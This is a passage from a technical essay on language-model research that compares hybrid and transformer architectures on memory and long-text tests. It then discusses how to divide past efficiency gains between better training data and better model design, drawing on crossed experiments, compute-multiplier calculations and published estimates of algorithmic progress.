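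Olmo Hybrid's Gated DeltaNet layers include short convolutions that mix neighbouring tokens, as Canon layers do. Olmo 3 has nothing similar, so some of the hybrid's advantage could come from this mixing rather than from recurrence. Adding Canon layers to Olmo 3 and repeating the comparison would test that.

### The weakness that standard scores hid

On the 13-task average at 8 billion parameters, the two improved recurrent models with Canon layers scored 68.0 and 68.2, slightly higher than the Canon transformer's 67.7. The result was very different on a simple memory test, in which the prompt states five people's birth years, with unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements, and then asks for one of the years.

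Without the unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers scored at least 99.5%, while the 8-billion-parameter recurrent models scored 95–98% and the worst of the smaller ones scored 72.5%. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter recurrent model scored 68.2%, while both transformers scored more than 97%. All these prompts were well within the models' training length.

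The recurrent models seem to learn this kind of recall more slowly than transformers do. They don't lack capacity, since five names and years would easily fit in their memory. A popular test that hides an artificial sentence about a "magic number" in a long text did not reveal the weakness at 500 tokens, where every model scored above 99%. The odd sentence stands out, which probably makes it easier to remember than an ordinary fact.

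These results strengthen the case that architecture caused Falcon Mamba's low RULER score, because the recurrent models here showed a similar weakness after training on the same data as the transformers.

A harder version of the memory test fails to separate the architectures for the opposite reason, which is that nearly every model is guessing. The model has to combine two statements, for example that Ann was born in the same year as Bob and that Bob was born in 1962. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored clearly above the 33% expected from guessing. They reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Equal scores near the guessing level don't show which architecture would learn the skill best.

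*Physics of Language Models* recommends testing such skills on artificial training data, where differences between architectures can appear in models with under 100 million parameters. Each run costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as one of the large runs. The artificial tests predicted several of the large-scale results, including the benefit of Canon layers. The tests show which architecture learns a chosen skill more easily, but not how much that skill will matter in a model trained on ordinary text.

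### OlmPool and the problem of changing one thing at a time

Most controlled experiments change one feature and leave the rest of the design alone. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, show how this can mislead. They trained OlmPool, a set of 26 transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order. They then gave each model the same 10 billion tokens of training on long documents. The models differed mainly in four features, all of which appear in the Olmo, Llama or Qwen families:

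- extra normalisation inside attention (QK norm), which makes training more stable;
- grouped-query attention, which saves memory;
- sliding windows, which limit most layers to the latest 4,096 tokens;
- pretraining on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

All 26 models had trained on the same text, but their scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens. The worst model scored 47% below the best.

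Most of the features did little damage alone. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by 9 points on average in models that had it. Testing them only in a model without grouped-query attention would have made them look almost harmless. The number of these four features in a model explained 67% of the variation in scores, more than a regression that gave each feature its own fixed effect.

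Ordinary tests were poor predictors of how well the models would handle long texts. The models' average on 16 short benchmarks explained only 17% of the variation in long-text scores, and their training loss explained 29%. Even their HELMET scores at 8,000 tokens, measured before the training on long documents, explained only 32%. Bertsch and colleagues had to train the models on long documents and test them on long prompts to find the problem.

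More data did not remove the differences. The worst design, trained on 50 billion tokens of long documents instead of 10 billion, still scored lower than Llama 3's design did after 1 billion. Another test extended checkpoints from a much longer pretraining run for two designs, and the better design stayed ahead from 140 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

Llama 3 is unusually easy to adapt to long text, but Meta had not disclosed its pretraining data, so it was unclear from released models whether the data or the architecture was responsible. When Bertsch and colleagues trained the architecture on their own data, it was among the best they tested. They conclude that the advantage is mainly architectural, so an unexplained gap between models is not always due to undisclosed data.

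OlmPool also makes Olmo Hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 on long prompts look less impressive, because Olmo 3 has two of the four harmful features, QK norm and sliding windows. Removing QK norm from Olmo 3's design and moving another normalisation step raised the HELMET score by 6 points. A hybrid may still handle long prompts better than a good transformer, but Olmo 3 is not the strongest transformer to compare it with.

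### Whether a corpus can favour one architecture

Even when both models are trained on the same text, it may suit one better than the other. The small models that developers use to choose a corpus are usually transformers, so the corpus could contain more of what transformers learn well.

The evidence suggests that any such bias is modest for ordinary pretraining data. Loss-to-loss curves barely moved when Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced a transformer with Mamba, and the three training corpora ranked in the same order on the five-task average for both architectures. Olmo Hybrid also beat Olmo 3 on most tasks, even though it was trained on data that the Olmo team had developed for a transformer. If that data favoured Olmo 3, the hybrid's true advantage would be larger than measured.

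The size of an architecture's lead can still depend on the evaluation text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) evaluated Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid on every token of a collection of prose, code and markup. In prose, the hybrid's loss was 0.038 nats lower on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 nats lower on function words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage nearly vanished on long repeated phrases. The transformer did better in artificial tests where the model had to close an open bracket or tag.

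On a validation text with equal numbers of content and function words, the hybrid's average advantage would be about 0.031 nats. If repeated boilerplate replaced 40% of the text, the advantage would fall to about 0.019 nats, even though neither model had changed. Li and Merrill suggest reporting the loss on repeated and new text separately, which requires almost no extra computation.

There are stronger signs that later stages of training favour one architecture. Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026) notes that much of the published work on long text used Llama models. In its experiments, the same procedure worked much better on Llama 3's design than on Olmo 3's or Qwen 3's. Olmo Hybrid's uneven results after instruction training could have a similar cause. Controlled comparisons are therefore safest before these stages, and comparisons of finished models should allow each architecture its own recipe.

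The direct test is to train both architectures on two corpora, one developed with each architecture. Here is an example with invented scores.

| | Transformer | Hybrid | Hybrid's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus developed with transformers | 60 | 61 | 1 |
| Corpus developed with hybrids | 58 | 62 | 4 |

The hybrid is better on both corpora, but its lead is 3 points larger on the corpus developed for it. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, each lead has a standard error of about 0.7, and the 3-point difference between the leads has a standard error of 1.0. The difference is probably real, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 5 points. Training three seeds for each combination of architecture and corpus would narrow the range to about 2 to 4 points and would cost about $1.2 million for 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens.

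## Measuring the shares of data and model design in past progress

Training two architectures on each of two corpora shows whether either corpus favours one of them. Researchers can use the same crossed design to divide several years of progress between data and model design, by training old and new model recipes on both old and new corpora. Recipes and corpora improve together in released models, but this design varies them separately. If the new recipe improves on the old one by more on one corpus than on the other, the share of progress credited to each depends on whether the change in data or in model design is counted first.

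### How to read a compute multiplier from two curves

A gain in points means different things at different scores, so researchers often convert it into a compute multiplier. They train each combination with several compute budgets, draw a curve through the results, and compare how much compute two curves need to reach the same level. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write the multiplier of design B over design A as

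π(ℓ) = C_A(ℓ) / C_B(ℓ),

where C_A(ℓ) and C_B(ℓ) are the compute that A and B need to reach loss ℓ. They find both from fitted curves of the form

L(C) = E + K × (C/C₀)^(−γ).

Here E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, K sets the height of the curve, γ sets how fast it falls, and C₀ is a fixed reference budget.

As an invented example, suppose both designs have the same E and a γ of 0.10, but K is 1 for the old design and 0.95 for the new one. The multiplier is then (1/0.95)^(1/0.10) ≈ 1.7 at every scale. If the new design's γ is 0.11 instead, the multiplier is 1.6 at C₀ and 3.7 at 10,000 times as much compute. A small error in a fitted exponent can therefore cause a large error in an extrapolated multiplier.

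Chen and colleagues found multipliers that grow with training compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as one that gains layers during training. At 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, it needed 1.8 times as much, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Their work also shows how much a comparison with an old model can exaggerate the effect of a design. Their largest model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matches the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with roughly 20 times less compute. Compared with a standard transformer that they trained on the same text, the compute advantage is a factor of 1.8. Most of the remaining factor of about 11 probably comes from other changes since 2020, such as better data and tuning, although the 1.8 is based on loss and the 20 on benchmark scores.

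When the corpora differ, loss favours the model whose training text resembles the test text, so a crossed experiment has to use benchmark scores. A model trained on the old corpus may then be unable to match the new corpus's score at any budget. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes curation that reaches the same performance faster from curation that raises the best attainable performance. It argues that curation can raise the best attainable performance only by correcting a mismatch between the training text and the target. A multiplier describes faster progress to the same performance well, but it can become infinite when the best attainable performance rises.

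### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In a crossed experiment published in September 2026, Patel and Han chose one open model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's and differ in optimiser, normalisation, position encoding, initial weights and learning-rate schedule, among other things. The oldest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more heavily filtered.

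Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and sequences of 2,048 tokens. Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each budget, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from its training corpus. Choosing by loss is safe here because it only compares models trained on the same corpus. They then scored the chosen models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Each point on their scaling curves is an average over at least three seeds.

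To get a multiplier, they took the reference's score at a given compute budget and looked for the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or corpus reached it. This avoids using scores that the old corpus can never reach. It measures how little compute the new data needs to match old results, but not how much the old data would need to match new ones.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years |
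|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | about 15 |
| Both, if the first two rows multiplied | 1.9 | about 44 |

Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from model design, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. This ratio is easy to misread as a statement about shares. Successive multipliers multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the share of data is

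ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) = 2.48 / 3.79 ≈ 66%.

By this measure, data account for about two thirds of the progress and model design for one third.

### Why the joint gain is 15 and not 44

The two-thirds figure assumes that the gains multiply to 44, but the measured joint gain is about 15. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The two values are about 2.4 standard errors apart if the ranges in the table are one standard deviation either way and the errors are independent.

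Yet the gains seem close to additive when measured in points. On a full grid of 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each corpus explain 88% of the variance in scores. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

Both results can hold, because when gains in score add, the compute multipliers multiply only if all the curves of score against the logarithm of compute are straight and parallel. In the invented example below, every combination of data and model design scores at the guessing level with 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the scores rise from there in straight lines with different slopes.

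| Recipe and corpus | Points gained per tenfold compute | Points above guessing at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Compute needed for 10 points | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, old | 5 | 10 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| New, old | 7 | 14 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 |
| Old, new | 11 | 22 | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ | 12 |
| New, new | 13 | 26 | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | 17 |

The point gains add up exactly at every budget. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the new recipe adds 4 points, the new corpus adds 12, and together they add 16. But the joint multiplier is 17, far below the product of the separate multipliers, 3.7 × 12 ≈ 44. The new–new model reaches the old score at such a small budget that neither improvement has had much effect. Patel and Han's real curves may bend differently, so this is only a possible explanation.

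If the joint gain is 15, the share due to data depends on which change is made first. This calculation assumes that both single multipliers are measured from the 2019 baseline. Changing the corpus first gives data a factor of 12 and leaves 15/12 = 1.25 for the recipe, so data account for 92% of the logarithmic gain. Changing the recipe first leaves 15/3.7 ≈ 4.1 for data, or 52%. The average of the two orders is 72%. Data contribute more than the recipe in either order, but the experiment only narrows their share to between just over half and nearly all of the gain.

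### Weak points of the experiment

**The choice of benchmarks.** The Pile is newer than OpenWebText but did much worse on the benchmarks, which were multiple-choice questions about everyday English text. It draws on 22 sources, including medical and scientific papers, program code, legal opinions, patents and parliamentary records, and little of this helps with such questions. On a suite of code and scientific writing, the Pile would probably have beaten OpenWebText, which would change the whole series of data multipliers.

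Part of the factor of 12 could also come from training on the test task, since recent filters may favour text that resembles it. Training all the models on the same task examples before testing them would show how large that part is.

Patel and Han had to extrapolate beyond their runs to get multipliers for the Pile and for the recipe of GPT-NeoX. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the NeoX recipe scored below the older GPT-2 recipe, although it had done better at smaller budgets and reached a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. They suspect that noise in the benchmarks caused the lower score. The Pile and NeoX multipliers affect the path between 2019 and 2025 more than the totals, which compare those two years.

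Patel and Han tuned only the peak learning rate. They searched for good values at five combinations of model size and training length, then used a formula to set the rate for the other runs. For OLMo 2, they used the settings its developers had published for small models. Patel and Han therefore expect the true uncertainty for recipes to exceed their error bars. Their version of GPT-3 also became unstable when trained on the Pile.

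The grid has only one run for each of its 49 combinations, so the 12% of the variance that the additive fit leaves unexplained mixes interactions with noise. The fit also uses 13 constants for 49 scores, and adjusting for this lowers the explained share from 88% to about 84%.

Repeated runs can reveal interactions that a single set of runs can miss. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a small transformer in 16 combinations, all on the same corpus. It first estimated the noise from one seed by assuming that most effects were zero, which implied a standard deviation of 0.020 nats between runs. Repeating every combination with a second seed lowered that estimate to 0.0036 nats. The large gains still mostly added up, but several small interactions appeared with both seeds. For example, a gate on the output of attention lowered the loss by 0.019 nats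 in the plain model but made almost no difference on average across the combinations. Repeating the recipe-by-corpus grid in the same way would show whether any of its 12% is more than noise.

### Whether data matter as much at larger scale

The largest compute budget in the experiment, 10¹⁹ FLOP, is 1/25,000 of Olmo 3 7B's. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens.

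Patel and Han give several reasons why data quality may matter less in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so useless text harms it a lot, while a large one can absorb more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering would also force developers to repeat a lot of data, because they now train many models on far more than the usual number of tokens per parameter.

They also think that their multipliers understate the value of model design. Much of that work has made large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Normalisation that stabilises a model with hundreds of billions of parameters may have no measurable effect on one with 290 million. Some designs, such as grouped-query attention, mainly make a finished model more efficient to run, which a training multiplier does not measure.

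A small experiment can understate the benefit of a larger corpus. A model trained on 5.8 billion tokens would not get through OpenWebText once, so the corpus's small size barely affects the result. A run of 15 trillion tokens would repeat it more than 1,600 times. For this reason, Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scale. A large-scale experiment could therefore find a smaller benefit from filtering but a larger benefit from having more text.

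Their corpora also leave out text that developers commission from experts and most of the synthetic text that leading developers now use. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, cites 6- to 9-fold efficiency gains from curation, filtering and synthetic text, and argues that open projects should spend 80% or more of their compute on data. At 80%, the training run gets only a fifth of the compute, so the better data must make training more than 5 times as efficient to outweigh the loss.

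### Estimates from historical models

Before the crossed experiment, most estimates of progress came from models that other people had already trained. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two old collections of well-edited text. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let the value of each parameter and token grow with the year Y:

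N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)),

D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀)).

N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and tokens that a model from the reference year Y₀ would need for the same result, and a and b measure yearly progress. If T_N and T_D are the times in which N_eff and D_eff double, the compute needed for a given loss halves in

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D).

For example, if parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and tokens every 12 months, the required compute would halve every 8 months.

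Ho and colleagues also found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Their NeurIPS version widens the range to about 2 to 22 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times, while the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold. No pair of models in the dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000 times.

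The study doesn't show how much of this gain came from data. A developer may need fewer tokens because the text is better or because the model learns more from each token, and Ho and colleagues state that their formula cannot distinguish the two. Compute also increased over time in their sample, which makes it hard to separate the effect of scale from progress. The regression by Mertens and colleagues doesn't isolate the share of data either, because its period effect combines better data with other improvements.

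### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers and removed one modern feature at a time, such as the activation function, position encoding, normalisation or optimiser. Most features gave less than a 2-fold gain. The full set of changes, including the move from LSTMs (an older recurrent design) to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so here too, combining the results of single experiments overstates the joint gain.

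Including rough estimates from other work for mixture-of-experts layers (2×), better datasets (3×) and tokenizers (1.6×) brings the total to about 76×, but 22,000× is still nearly 300 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to scale. In their runs, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Modern and early transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate.

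They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level of typical notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Multiplier at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better division of compute between parameters and tokens | 3.7 |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. The second row is the change from the recommendations of Kaplan and colleagues to those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

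The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 does not measure the contribution of data, because Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the corpus. They list data selection as only one possible cause, alongside tokenizers, other innovations and errors in their exponents. Those errors could be large, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude further.

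Because some efficiency gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute, its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

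On data, they note that most older web corpora are within a factor of 3 of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, although the DCLM paper claims a factor of 10 for its corpus. They cite Patel and Han's result as a sign that newer corpora could have a larger effect. The DCLM tests used at least ten times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, so they are some evidence that the benefit of better data persists after a moderate increase in scale.

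### The argument that algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that forecasters should treat progress as the product of compute, algorithms and data, because the usual term "algorithmic progress" covers everything except compute. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the improvement to larger corpora and, above all, to text that closely matches the tasks used to test models. He also points to the large sums that AI companies pay for data labelling.

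The example is suggestive, but Qwen3 and Llama 2 also differ in training compute and later training. Millidge proposed, but did not run, an experiment that would train old and new recipes on old and new data with fixed compute. He bet that most of the gain would come from the data. Patel and Han's result matches his prediction for small models and easy benchmarks.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) sorts algorithmic progress into five groups: the learning algorithm itself, methods for handling long text, software optimisation for particular hardware, data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that are hard to express as efficiency. Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.

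As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's benchmark results for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests this division of the 600-fold saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600.

Byrnes's factors of 8 for data and 5 for the algorithm are close to Patel and Han's 12.0 and 3.7, but they only weakly support those estimates because Byrnes did not measure them. He chose plausible factors that multiply to the known total, and swapping the two would give the same total.

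Readers of Byrnes's post disputed several of his numbers. One listed many recent methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited the Muon optimiser alone with a twofold gain. The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given HellaSwag score with about a tenth of the compute used by two model families from 2023, and gave this as an example of a gain without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus had about 20 times as much text from books. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because nobody has used Gopher's recipe to train a model on the later models' corpus.

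In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho partly accepted both lines of criticism. He now says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer and attributes much of the measured gain to better data and to a few designs whose benefit grows with scale. He regards synthetic data and distillation as the strongest part of Millidge's case. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, but the compute figure is that low only because it excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

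Ho is not convinced that either explanation is sufficient. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, and Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation goes far beyond their runs. He guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This estimate includes training after pretraining.

### Disagreements about definitions and about facts

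| Estimate | What it measures | Where better data count | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on two fixed collections of text | Within algorithmic progress | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 compute | Left out of the total | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Ten benchmarks, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Separately | 1.51 for data, 1.24 for recipes |
| Byrnes | Informal estimate since 2018 | In their own group within algorithmic progress | 1.3 for the learning algorithm |
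| Epoch AI (2026) | Capabilities, including later training | Within software progress | about 10 |

Some of these figures conflict less than they seem. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the gain to the transformer, and Patel and Han to data, but Patel and Han's oldest recipe is already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the gain from adopting it. For the years after 2018, Byrnes's 1.3 and Patel and Han's 1.24 agree well. The two groups also use different measures. A filter that selects educational pages can raise a model's exam scores a great deal without making it much better at predicting old newspaper text, so loss on fixed text may miss much of the benefit of better data.

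Whether better data counts as algorithmic progress is purely a matter of definition. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes data quality in the efficiency gains "often called algorithmic progress". Byrnes also lists data under algorithmic progress but keeps it apart from the learning algorithm, while Millidge treats data and algorithms as two separate factors. Synthetic text is harder to classify. One reader told Byrnes that it should count as an algorithmic gain because better algorithms produce it. Moving it between the data and algorithm categories would change both shares of past progress, even though the models would be the same.

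A similar question arises when an old design becomes more valuable at larger scale. Byrnes imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except compute. If the transformer's lead over LSTMs grew tenfold, he argues, the 2024 method would estimate a tenfold algorithmic gain for a period with no new algorithms. Another reader doubted this, because the sample contains many transformers of different sizes and dates, which should let the method separate the effect of compute from that of time. A test on simulated data could show whether it does.

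The other factual disagreements concern scale. Nobody has measured whether the transformer's advantage over LSTMs keeps growing up to 10²² FLOP, or whether a better corpus is still worth a factor of 12 when models are thousands of times larger. Repeating Patel and Han's grid at 10²¹ FLOP, 100 times their largest budget, would take about 4.9 × 10²² FLOP with one run per cell and no tuning. That is about the compute needed to train one 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, and it would cost roughly $100,000.
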